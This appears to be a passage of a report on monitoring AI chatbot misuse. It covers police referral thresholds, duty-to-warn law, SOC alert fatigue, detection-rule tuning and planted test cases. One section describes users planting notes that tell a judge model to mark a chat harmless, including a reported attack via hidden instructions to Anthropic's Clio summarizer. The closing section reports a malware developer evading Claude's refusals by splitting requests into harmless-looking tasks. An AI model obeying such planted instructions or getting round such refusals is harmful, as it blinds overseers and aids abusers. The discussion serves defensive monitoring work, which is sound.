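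Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford University studied what happens to such reports after a company sends them (*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, 2024). They interviewed 66 people from technology platforms, the police, NCMEC and other organizations. Police officers said they had far more reports than they could investigate, and they often couldn't tell which ones would lead them to a child in danger. Two reports may look equally minor until an investigation shows that one is about a person who is abusing a child.

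Many platforms made this harder by leaving out useful information about the user or the offense. Some reports concerned memes shared as a joke or out of outrage. If nobody at the platform had opened a file, the police might also need a warrant to open it.

A company can fairly easily reduce its own workload by reporting everything that looks suspicious. It faces a penalty for failing to report, but usually none for reporting too much. The false alerts then go to police, who know less about the classifier than the company does. Officers who read hundreds of useless reports are likely to get worse at noticing the important one, so alert fatigue moves from the company's reviewers to the police.

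The same could happen to violence referrals if companies started to refer thousands of people a month. Each would probably take longer to check than an image, because an officer may have to visit someone to learn whether a threat is serious.

### The case for a lower threshold

The strongest reason to refer more users is that the police may know things the company doesn't learn from a conversation, such as that the user owns a gun, has threatened a neighbor or has just left a psychiatric ward. Van Rootselaar had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on Roblox, a gaming platform. Neither company could see what the other had. Each signal was ambiguous, but somebody with both would have had more reason to worry.

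A missed attack can also do far more harm than an unnecessary police visit. The visit can be frightening and humiliating, but the attack can kill eight people. As with severity tiers, a small chance of many deaths justifies a quick review by someone competent, and only the police can look at anything beyond the user's account.

These arguments assume the police would do something useful with the information. Nobody knows what the RCMP would have done with a referral in June 2025. Officers might have visited the home and found nothing to justify an arrest. But they would have had eight months to connect the referral with anything else they learned.

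### The case against

Lowering the threshold for referrals mostly adds weaker cases. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI makes 200 referrals a quarter, and 10% of them concern real planners. It then lowers the threshold and makes 2,000 referrals, but only 2% of them concern real planners. This pattern is typical of any detector.

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
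| Referrals | 200 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Real planners | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Other people | 180 | 1,960 | 1,780 |
| Precision | 10% | 2% | 1.1% |

The change catches twice as many planners, but for each additional one the police also contact 89 other people. If a first check takes four hours, the police spend 360 hours per additional planner, or nine weeks of one officer's time. That time is worth spending if it prevents a mass shooting. The objection is mostly about the other 89 people, some of whom will be writers or people in a crisis. A police visit to someone in a crisis can go badly wrong. In some countries, a person may also have good reason to fear the police whatever they wrote.

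Privacy is a separate objection. A referral shows authorities what someone typed in private, and they can use it against that person, perhaps in an unrelated case. The information can also spread further than the company intended, as when the Brazilian farmer's messages passed through the FBI.

People may also stop asking for help if a chatbot could report them. Those who are frightened by their own violent thoughts especially need to talk to somebody. ChatGPT recommended professional help to Van Rootselaar more than 500 times, and someone else might take that advice. Research on therapists gives some support to this worry. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states with and without laws that require therapists to warn of a patient's threats, and estimated that mandatory laws raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have said less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients.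 This is only one statistical estimate, and it may not apply to chatbots.

Dangerous users can also leave. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports OpenAI's account of the chat logs, in which Van Rootselaar complained about the newer version of ChatGPT after it repeatedly redirected her, and said she would switch to other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. A well-known policy of reporting users could lead others to leave too.

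The threshold that OpenAI used in June 2025 was probably too high, since it apparently ruled out a referral that several of its own staff wanted. That doesn't mean companies should refer every disturbing account. It seems best to lower the threshold moderately and agree with the police on how they should respond to low-confidence referrals, for example by checking records before visiting anyone. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised Canada could make such an agreement possible there.

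A company can also alert people other than the police. Parents who link their account to a teenager's may receive a notice if software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The notice contains only what they need to support the teenager's safety, and they can't read the conversations. In April, OpenAI said that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact for similar notices. These notices are a gentler response than calling the police when a user may hurt themselves. They are riskier when the user may hurt others, because relatives can be among the targets, as they were in Tumbler Ridge.

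### The duty to warn in US courts

No general US law requires an AI company to tell the police that a user may become violent. The Stored Communications Act, which restricts when providers may disclose users' messages, allows but does not require them to give messages to the government if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The act may not cover chatbots. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases, ruled that OpenAI had failed to show that it applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the release of most of the chat logs, which OpenAI had wanted to keep sealed. The act therefore probably would not have stopped OpenAI from reporting a real emergency.

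The plaintiffs therefore have to find a duty in negligence law. People normally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case in which a patient told his therapist he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

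OpenAI argues that it has no such "special duty to warn." A therapist knows a patient personally and is trained to judge how dangerous they are, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its employees will never encounter most of them. Its argument is strongest if Van Rootselaar never named a victim, because the therapist's duty normally concerns someone the therapist could identify.

The plaintiffs have a good answer to part of this. OpenAI's reviewers had read this account, unlike millions of others, and some of the company's staff thought it dangerous enough to report to the police. The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI did more than carry someone else's messages, because ChatGPT took part in the conversations.

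If a ruling for the plaintiffs based the duty on what employees had actually read, a company could reduce its liability by hiring fewer reviewers. A duty based on what a reasonably careful company would have noticed would avoid this, but courts would have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable. Either kind of duty would also encourage companies to refer doubtful cases, since a wrongful referral rarely leads to a lawsuit as large as one over a mass shooting.

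The courts may not reach these issues soon. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It is making a similar argument about duty in Florida, where a woman sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

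### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's federal privacy law also permits, but does not require, a company to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Bill C-34, which was before a House of Commons committee in early December 2026, would require chatbot operators to take measures "to ensure intervention in crisis situations," according to the bill's summary, published by the Parliament of Canada.

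According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, operators would also have to publish a digital safety plan. The plan would describe any protocols they have for escalating serious risks to the police, including risks of death or serious injury, and include data on how often they notify the police. This resembles breach notification more than a duty to warn, because operators would have to disclose how they make referrals but could apparently still decide when to make one.

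The crisis measures might require more, depending on details that haven't been settled. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticizes the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee in late November.

Critics worry that vague duties and large fines would push companies into reporting too much. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times notes that penalties could reach 3% of a company's global revenue, and argues that chatbot companies would become intermediaries between users and the police. Experience with the CyberTipline suggests the worry about excessive reporting is reasonable. If Parliament penalizes companies for missed referrals, it should also make them report how many referrals the police found useful, which would require the police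 to tell them.

Requiring companies to monitor and report users also raises a constitutional problem. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on how the bill affects rights, lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights involved. That right limits the state. A company that reads its own logs and chooses to call the police is acting privately, but if the law specified what it must look for and whom it must report, its review would be much closer to a police search.

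## Alert fatigue

Police officers working through CyberTipline reports, like analysts in a SOC, spend most of their time on cases that lead to nothing. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and judgment that this causes. People also use the term for three other problems, which often occur together with it but have different causes:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Usual cause | What to change first |
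|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | Analysts stop taking alerts seriously | Long experience of alerts that lead to nothing | The detection rules |
| Overload | Nobody opens some of the alerts | More alerts than working hours | Staffing, grouping or automation |
| Burnout | People become exhausted and detached, or quit | Repetitive work with little control, or disturbing material | Management and the work itself |
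| Loss of vigilance | Someone who is trying hard misses a real case | Real cases are very rare, or the shift is too long | Practice cases and breaks |

Adding staff can relieve overload but make another problem worse. If a team doubles its staff, the same share of its alerts will be false, and each analyst will see half as many real cases.

Surveys often fail to separate these problems. In *Anton's Alert Fatigue* (Security Boulevard, 2024), the security specialist Anton Chuvakin collects figures that he finds conflicting and mostly useless. According to one, SOC teams ignore 62% of their alerts, but they may have run out of time or learned that the alerts are worthless. Chuvakin also points out that some alerts are exhausting even in small numbers. He recalls an analyst who had to open tickets with three IT teams and spend two days to show that one alert was false.

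### The Target breach

In November 2013, thieves broke into the network of Target, a large American retailer, apparently with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They put malware on the cash registers to copy customers' card details. On November 30, the Saturday after Thanksgiving, they installed more malware on a Target server to send the data out.

According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target had bought a $1.6 million detection system from the security firm FireEye a few months earlier. The system detected the malware and raised an alert. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alert to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody stopped the attack.

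The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which committee staff compiled from press reports and outside analyses, describes several more warnings. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around November 28. FireEye's system raised further alerts when the thieves updated their malware around midnight on December 2. They began moving data out of the network that day and continued for about two weeks. Target learned of the breach from the US Justice Department on December 12. The thieves took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

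Many accounts say that Target ignored the alert, but Target said its team evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up" (Associated Press, *Target acknowledges it didn't take immediate action on cyber breach alert*, 2014).

Outside experts disagreed about how forgivable Target's failure to act on the alert was. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* quotes two who thought the team probably received hundreds of such alerts a day. This one had the generic name "malware.binary", which gave the team very little information. But Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, blamed the company's incident response and quoted a Bloomberg Businessweek report that the alarms should have been impossible to miss.

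The breach shows that a correct alert can reach people in time and still achieve nothing. None of these accounts establishes that fatigue was the cause, because none reports how many similar alerts the team had received, how many had been real, or how carefully somebody examined this one. The Senate staff wrote only that the team could have taken the alert for a false positive if the system was often raising alarms. The team may also have had too little information or made a bad judgment.

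False alarms probably did contribute to the breach in another way. FireEye's system could delete malware automatically, but Target had turned that function off. The two experts said that most customers did so, because the system sometimes flagged harmless data and could halt email and web traffic. So even if the staff in Minneapolis were alert, false alarms had already made automatic deletion too risky to use. AI companies have the same problem when a classifier makes too many mistakes to ban users without human review.

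### Experiments on false alarms and rare attacks

Layman and Roden tested the effect of false alarms in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They randomly divided 52 volunteers into two groups and later excluded one who had failed an attention check. Each volunteer judged 50 impossible-travel alarms. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

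| | 50% false (25 people) | 86% false (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Mean precision | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Median recall | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mean recall | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Median time taken | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Mean share of alarms judged correctly | 75% | 76% |

The second group's median precision is 59% lower than the first group's. The paper's abstract gives this difference as 47%, which matches the difference in means.

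Most of the second group's lower precision probably comes from its larger share of false alarms, rather than from false alarms damaging people's judgment. Suppose a volunteer escalates 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones. Given 25 of each, the volunteer would escalate 20 real alarms and 5 false ones, a precision of 80%. Given 7 real alarms and 43 false ones, the same volunteer would escalate 5.6 real ones and 8.6 false ones on average, a precision of 39%. The second group's actual results are close to this, and both groups judged about three-quarters of their alarms correctly.

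The second group took about 40% longer, perhaps because its members saw too few real alarms to learn what one looks like. False alarms may also take longer to judge than real ones, but the researchers didn't check this.

The difference in recall was not statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The second group had only seven real alarms, so each miss lowered a volunteer's recall by 14 percentage points.

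Nobody worked for more than an hour, and most of the volunteers came from a university's computing courses and mailing lists. The two groups also reported similar levels of frustration. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how months of false alarms affect a professional.

In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, where each person received only three. Layman and Roden suggest that recall may suffer mainly when real cases are this rare, which would explain why they found no clear effect at 14%.

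People miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have found it in radiologists and airport screeners as well as students. In one artificial baggage-screening task, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute such misses mostly to people demanding more evidence before they report a target. People's ability to tell a target from a harmless item changes much less.

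Feedback can make the effect stronger, presumably because it teaches people how rare the targets are. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories can drift in the opposite direction, including milder examples as clear ones become rarer. A reviewer who seldom learns what happened to a user could dismiss a real threat out of habit or eventually treat a gloomy poem as a threat.

Automated checks can improve or worsen vigilance, depending on what they remove. A spam filter removes most of the attacks and leaves the harmless mail, so attacks become rarer and people miss a larger share of those that get through. Sawyer and Hancock call this the "prevalence paradox." A second check on flagged conversations mostly removes harmless ones. In the example of a company with a million conversations a day, it raised the share of real cases among reviewers' alerts from 0.19% to 8%. The second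 check would therefore probably help reviewers notice real cases as well as save them time.

### Burnout without too many alerts

For *Humans Are Dynamic* (2017), Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues had an anthropologist train five computer science students to observe their own workplaces. Over four years, the students took jobs as analysts in two university SOCs and three corporate ones. They expected urgent detective work but found the job mostly boring.

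The first student burned out within a few weeks. His job was to search through 70 gigabytes of logs a day to find which machine and user each malware alert concerned, which needed intense concentration but no thought. Each alert took about ten minutes and he handled at least 15 a day, so this work filled only two or three hours and didn't overload him. The alerts weren't necessarily false, either.

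The researchers blame management. A SOC has to protect its organization and justify its budget, and managers often justify the budget by counting closed tickets. Analysts then avoid difficult cases, learn little, and never earn the access or freedom they need for more interesting work. Written procedures help newcomers but frustrate experienced analysts who aren't allowed to question them.

This account is detailed and believable, but it comes from a few newcomers in five workplaces and gives no burnout rates. Alahmadi and colleagues study exhaustion caused by false alarms, whereas this account describes burnout that could occur even in a SOC with excellent detection rules.

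The students and analysts built a tool that automatically collected the basic facts about each malware alert. It cut ten minutes of work to ten seconds, which gave analysts more time to investigate. But the SOC's manager saw how easy the tool was to use and told a compliance analyst to handle malware alerts too, although the job was outside his expertise. The researchers had to redesign the tool before he could use it comfortably. AI companies that automate part of a reviewer's job should expect something similar, because managers can easily turn the saved time into a higher quota.

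### Better detection rules

A few bad rules can cause most of the needless work. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) examines about 30 million alerts from two customers of a commercial SOC over 390 days, during which the SOC reported 42 incidents. Of the rules that produced any alerts, about 80% produced fewer than one a day.

The researchers compared 182 rules that looked for similar attacks in different ways:

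| Design choice | Example | Effect on needless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the malicious act itself, instead of something that often accompanies it | Look for a scanner's test of a particular flaw, instead of the scanner's name | 78% fewer in one group of 81 rules |
| Alert only if the attack worked | Wait for the server's reply to show that it granted access | 36% fewer among nine rules for the Log4Shell flaw |
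| Limit repeated alerts (throttling) | Send at most one alert a minute for each outside address | 99% fewer among the same nine rules |
| Use a broad pattern to catch variants | Match several administrator pages with one rule | More alerts in three of six groups |

Some of these groups are very small, so the percentages are rough. In a more practical test, a senior analyst rewrote some of the noisiest rules, and the SOC ran the old and new versions side by side for 27 days. The new rules produced 98% fewer alerts, a reduction of 167,245. On a public collection of recorded attacks, they still detected every type of successful attack that the old ones had. This is good evidence that one SOC could fix its worst rules, though other SOCs may have different problems.

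Misuse-monitoring teams could apply most of these principles. A classifier that flags any mention of pipe bombs detects a topic that often accompanies misuse, so it will also flag historians and crime writers. One that looks for assembly instructions in the model's answer detects something closer to the harm. Alerting only when the model helped would also save work, as long as the company still records refused requests.

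Throttling alerts suits writers who set off the same classifier many times. Eleven violent scenes from one novelist should produce one case. But a limit set too broadly could hide a change in what the user is doing. If the novelist stops writing scenes and asks when a real office closes, the system should raise a new alert. Each limit should therefore cover only one account and one type of misuse, and a more severe message should override it.

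Grouping and ranking alerts also help, but they can't make up for bad detection. Chuvakin notes that the industry has tried both for decades without curing alert fatigue. He warns that analysts who open only the top five of 500 alerts may miss a real attack ranked 112th.

### How tuning creates blind spots

A team under pressure can quickly reduce its alerts by turning off the rules that seem to find nothing. In Teuwen and Zambon's data, 10 of the 42 incidents set off only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, including one rule that had gone more than nine years without an update. SOCs often disable old rules, but the SOC in this study would have missed almost a quarter of its known incidents if it had disabled all rules that old.

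One of the useful old rules, last updated in 2014, was written to detect Zeus malware. It detected an infection by different malware that chose its web addresses in a similar way. An engineer who knew that Zeus was no longer common might reasonably have deleted the rule.

Every exception also gives attackers something to imitate. If a company stops flagging exploit code in conversations that mention a security course, attackers who learn this will mention a security course. An exception for a vetted customer's account is safer because an attacker would have to steal or fake the account.

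A less obvious problem with tuning by past results is that fatigued analysts may have dismissed real cases, which would make a good rule look useless in the records. A team will want to turn off a rule whose last thousand alerts all led to nothing, even though one of them may have been real. If Target's engineers had reviewed their alerts on December 1, 2013, the one from November 30 would have looked like another false positive.

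Before removing a noisy rule, a team should test it on old confirmed cases and recheck a sample of the alerts it produced. The team can also keep the rule but stop its alerts from interrupting analysts. The SOC that Teuwen and Zambon studied treated about 9,000 of its rules as informational. Their alerts didn't start investigations, but analysts could consult them while working on something else. A misuse-monitoring team could treat weak signals the same way, for example by showing a reviewer an account's refused requests only after a stronger signal has flagged the account.

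### Planted test cases

Airports in many countries use software that sometimes adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener learns immediately afterward that it was a test. Airports do this mainly to train screeners and check their performance, but it might also help screeners notice real threats.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students who searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When they added 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary displays, the students found more of the real Ts and made hardly any more false alarms. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, and feedback wasn't essential.

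In a later experiment, the students looked for both T and O. The planted cases helped mainly with the letter that appeared in them most often. If this also applies to reading conversations, planted fraud cases will do little to help reviewers recognize someone planning violence.

Other evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the effect. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people examine each image.

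SOCs can plant attacks too. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) presents a system that injects recorded attacks into a SOC's live traffic. The analysts don't know when an attack will come or what it will look like, and software later compares their reports with the correct answers. The system is designed to measure performance, so it doesn't show whether planted attacks make analysts more alert.

An AI company could plant invented conversations, or old confirmed cases with the identifying details changed. This could take a lot of reviewers' time. Planted displays made up a sixth of what Becker and colleagues' students saw in the test condition. At that rate, a reviewer who handles 48 alerts in an eight-hour shift, at ten minutes each, would spend 80 minutes of the shift on planted cases. A smaller number might work, but that would need testing.

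The planted cases also have to be realistic and varied, or reviewers will learn to recognize the tests instead of the misuse. The system should tell reviewers that a case was planted as soon as they decide on it. Otherwise a colleague might try to identify the victim of an invented attack or call the police.

### Breaks and changes of task

People's attention also declines during a shift. According to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss group that studies airport security, busy airport screeners started to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes. Their performance declined slowly at first, then faster. The European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over a session.

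Reviewers probably don't need a break every 20 minutes. They read at their own pace, and a long conversation is more varied than the suitcases a baggage screener watches. An AI company could decide how long reviewers should work between breaks by checking whether they miss more planted cases late in a shift.

Varying reviewers' tasks might reduce burnout as well as help them stay attentive. A reviewer could spend part of the week improving a classifier, writing test cases or investigating a group of linked accounts. Classifier engineers would also learn which alerts waste reviewers' time. But a team that rotates people too often will keep handing unfinished cases to someone who hasn't read the account.

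### Language models as first-line reviewers

A language model can read a flagged conversation, look up the account's history, summarize the case and recommend a decision. It can review the five-thousandth alert as carefully as the first. OpenAI's reasoning models already do some of this work.

Security workers have traditionally wanted a person involved. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 18 of 20 practitioners agreed that automated systems can't do detection and preliminary analysis alone. They answered before today's models existed, so their view reflects the tools they had more than what is possible now. In late 2024, Chuvakin still dismissed the idea of a SOC without people, but he expected AI to take over much of the mental work of triage soon.

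AI companies have promoted this use of their models for years. When OpenAI proposed GPT-4 for content moderation in 2023, it said the model could relieve some of the mental burden on human moderators. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-4 labeled content about as well as lightly trained people but worse than experienced ones. Current models are far stronger, so that comparison probably understates what they can do.

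The time a model saves depends on what people do with its decisions. In the example of a million conversations a day, the second check dismissed about 4,900 alerts a day. Suppose a language model does this check and the company asks people to confirm each dismissal. At one minute each, this would take about 82 hours a day, compared with 18 for the alerts that the model passes on. The dismissed alerts would contain about one real case a day, making real cases far rarer than the attacks that Sawyer and Hancock's participants missed, so reviewers would probably soon start to approve every dismissal.

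It would be better to have people carefully examine a small random sample of the dismissals. The company should also have a person look at every case in its top severity tier, whatever the model recommends.

**Users can try to instruct the judge model.** Someone who suspects that a model will review their messages can add a note saying that the conversation is an approved safety test and should be marked harmless. The attack on Anthropic's Clio system worked partly through hidden instructions to the model that summarized the chats. A company can train its judge to treat everything in a conversation as evidence, never as instructions, and can flag such notes, since few innocent people write them. A subtler user will leave out the instructions and invent a convincing innocent story, which can fool human reviewers too.

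The detector and the judge model are likely to make the same mistakes if they come from the same model family or learned from similar examples. Unlike a tired person, who misses cases more or less at random, a model may miss the same kind of case every time, and an attacker who discovers the gap can keep using it. Using a different model as the judge helps somewhat. Giving it evidence beyond the flagged message, such as the account's history, may help more.

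**People may approve whatever the model recommends.** Layman and Roden describe earlier experiments in which people who couldn't check whether an alarm was correct tended to obey all alarms or ignore all of them, because it was quicker. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary can't check its recommendation either, so the summary should quote the important messages and link to the rest of the conversation. In some cases, the company could hide the model's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an opinion. If reviewers agree with the model much more often when they see its recommendation first, they are probably relying on it too heavily.

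The safest way to save analysts' time is probably to have models gather information, as the tool in Sundaramurthy and colleagues' study did. This is safer because a mistake in a summary is easier to catch than a wrongly dismissed alert that nobody will open again. But a large company will still have to let software dismiss most of its alerts.

### What reviewers have to read

SOC analysts mostly read logs, but reviewers at an AI company may have to read about child abuse, suicide and fantasies of mass murder, sometimes for hours. Reading this material can harm them even if they have plenty of time for each case and every alert is correct.

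The best-known evidence comes from social media. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by U.S. content moderators who said their work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other psychological injuries. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing.

Text alone can be distressing too. In January 2023, TIME reported on workers in Kenya who had labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter. All four workers it interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. Their employer, the contractor Sama, said it had offered counseling. A lawsuit and four interviews can't show how common such harm is, but they are evidence that reading alone can cause it.

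The Kenyan workers also disagreed with Sama about the workload. Three of them said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of bans, appeals or reports to authorities, but neither appears to publish how many cases each reviewer of users' conversations handles in a shift or how many alerts nobody opens. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report how many people moderate content in each language and how the company trains and supports them. AI companies could publish the same information without helping anyone evade detection.

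Some remedies for alert fatigue also reduce reviewers' exposure to disturbing material. With fewer false alerts, they read fewer violent stories, and in obvious cases a model's summary can spare them the worst passages. But a reviewer who has to tell a novelist from someone planning violence may need to read the user's exact words. It seems sensible to show the summary first and let the reviewer decide how much of the original to read.

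Specialization is harder to get right. If a small group handles all the cases about violence, its members become good at them but also read far more violence than anyone else. If the company spreads the cases across the whole team, each reviewer sees too few real ones to learn from. A reasonable compromise is a specialist group whose members spend only part of each week on these cases and can leave without harming their careers.

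Reviewers may also worry about dismissing the case of a user who later kills people, as could have happened to anyone who handled the Tumbler Ridge account. Requiring two reviewers to agree before dismissing a top-tier case would spread that responsibility and might catch some mistakes. Laboratory studies have had mixed results on whether a second person reduces the low-prevalence effect, so the main benefit may be to the reviewers.

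## Measuring whether monitoring works

Planted test cases show how attentive reviewers are, but a company also needs to know how much misuse its whole system misses. SOCs also struggle to measure what they miss, and few of the numbers they usually report help much.

### Four common SOC measures

- **Time to detect:** how long an attack had been going on when the SOC discovered it.
- **Time to respond:** how long the SOC then took to act.
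- **Alerts closed:** how many alerts analysts finished with in a day or a month.
- **Share of real attacks found:** the SOC's recall.

Yang and colleagues give figures for the first two. They studied the SOC's reports on 227 successful attacks at the center in Illinois between 2002 and 2022. The SOC detected 66% of the attacks on the day they began, but investigating one took 53 days on average.

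The 66% figure probably overstates the SOC's performance. Analysts established the starting time of only 123 of the 227 attacks. Detection times can't be calculated for the others, which may well have been harder to spot, and the reports don't include attacks that nobody found. The 53-day average, however, makes the SOC look slower than it was. It comes from only 28 attacks, one of which took 253 days, and it covers the work of establishing what had happened, which can continue long after the attacker is gone.

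In the database break-in of November 2021, the first alert came two minutes after the attacker got in. An analyst recognized the attack and cut the server off almost three and a half hours later, at 7:11 a.m. At about 6 p.m. the SOC blocked outside access to the databases on certain other servers, and on December 23 it recovered a copy of the server for detailed examination. The time to respond was three and a half hours, 14 hours or six weeks, depending on which step counts as the response. A SOC that skipped the later steps and just wiped the server and closed the ticket would have had a shorter average response time.

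Working hours also affect detection times. The SOC discovered attacks most often on Mondays and between 8 and 10 in the morning, although more attacks began outside working hours than during them. Hiring a night shift could shorten detection times without any change to the detection rules.

Judging analysts by how many alerts they close rewards them for dismissing alerts. If 1 alert in 100 is real, an analyst who dismisses everything unread will close more alerts than anyone else and be right 99% of the time. An AI company that sets quotas for its reviewers creates the same incentive.

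A falling number of alerts is just as hard to interpret. The rules may have improved, somebody may have deleted a useful rule, or a server may have stopped sending logs. At the Illinois center, better rules explain part of the drop in daily alerts, but some of it probably had nothing to do with the SOC, because the earlier period included intensive scanning by a new variant of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. The count also depends on how software groups events, since the center's tool may report a scan of 200 machines as one alert. When the researchers counted each targeted machine separately, the total rose from 14.4 million to 49.5 million.

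### Misses that nobody reports

The share of real attacks that a SOC finds would be the most useful of the four measures, but it can calculate this only if it knows about the attacks it missed. This is the problem of ground truth, the facts used to check a detector.

A SOC eventually learns about many of the attacks it missed, because the damage is on its own systems. Files disappear, a user complains about a strange login, or another organization calls, as the Justice Department did with Target. In Illinois, users and other outside sources revealed the four attacks that network alerts had missed.

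An AI company gets much less of this information because the harm happens outside its systems. A pensioner cheated by a fraudster's letters may not know that a model wrote them, and the police may never ask. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see an influence operation once the operation is live. Its September report also describes a consultant who used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local models, so the ban didn't shut it down.

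A company may not be able to tell for certain whether even the cases it catches are misuse. Anthropic banned several scientists whose work on viruses and toxins could have helped a weapons program, but it doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. A count of confirmed misuse therefore depends partly on the company's policy and its reviewers' judgment.

Anthropic tries to measure the results of influence operations with the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6. Of the eight operations it rated in September, only the one in the Central African Republic reached 4. Early bans may have limited their spread, but Anthropic notes that such operations often fail to find an audience anyway. The ratings therefore can't show how much harm the monitoring prevented.

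### Random samples and the rule of three

A company can look for misuse that its monitoring missed by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. If reviewers read 3,000 and find no misuse, the rest may still contain some, because a sample this small could easily be clean by luck.

If the true rate of misuse is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

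(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean conversations, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000.

The imaginary company with a million conversations a day catches about 8.6 serious cases a day with its two automated checks. The table shows what it could conclude from clean samples of different sizes:

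| Unflagged conversations read, with no misuse found | Highest plausible rate | Cases it could be missing each day | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Under 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 8% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 46% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 90% |

Reading 300,000 conversations at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, and the company would learn only that it probably catches at least about half of the serious cases. A language model could read far more, with people checking whatever it flags, but this helps only if the model doesn't miss the same cases as the original classifier. Sampling also means reading the conversations of people who gave no reason for suspicion, and the company can't read conversations from customers with zero data retention.

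Random samples work much better for common misuse than for rare misuse. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is spam, a sample of 3,000 will contain three spam conversations on average, and a sample of 30,000 will give a decent estimate of the rate.

For rarer misuse, the company can sample most heavily where it expects to find something. Suppose 10,000 conversations a day score just below the threshold for an alert, and reviewers read 500 of them at random and find two frauds. Each conversation they read represents 20 in the group, so the team is probably missing around 40 frauds a day there, though an estimate based on two cases is very rough. The estimate also leaves out any fraud that the classifier scored as completely harmless.

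In a more targeted search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped a weapons program. A search like this is good for finding cases, but it can't provide a rate for all users because Anthropic chose where to look.

### Red teams, bounties and tips

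A company can also create its own ground truth. Testers could open ordinary accounts and act out a fraud or a planned attack over several weeks, without telling the reviewers. Because the testers know when the misuse began, they can measure how long each stage takes and, if a case is missed, find out at which stage.

These exercises are slow, so the samples will be small. If the team catches 14 of 20 invented offenders, its measured recall is 70%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The result also applies only to the kinds of misuse that the testers thought of. In Anthropic's September report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, who got further by dividing the work into web-development tasks that looked harmless. A test made up only of openly malicious requests would have missed this weakness.

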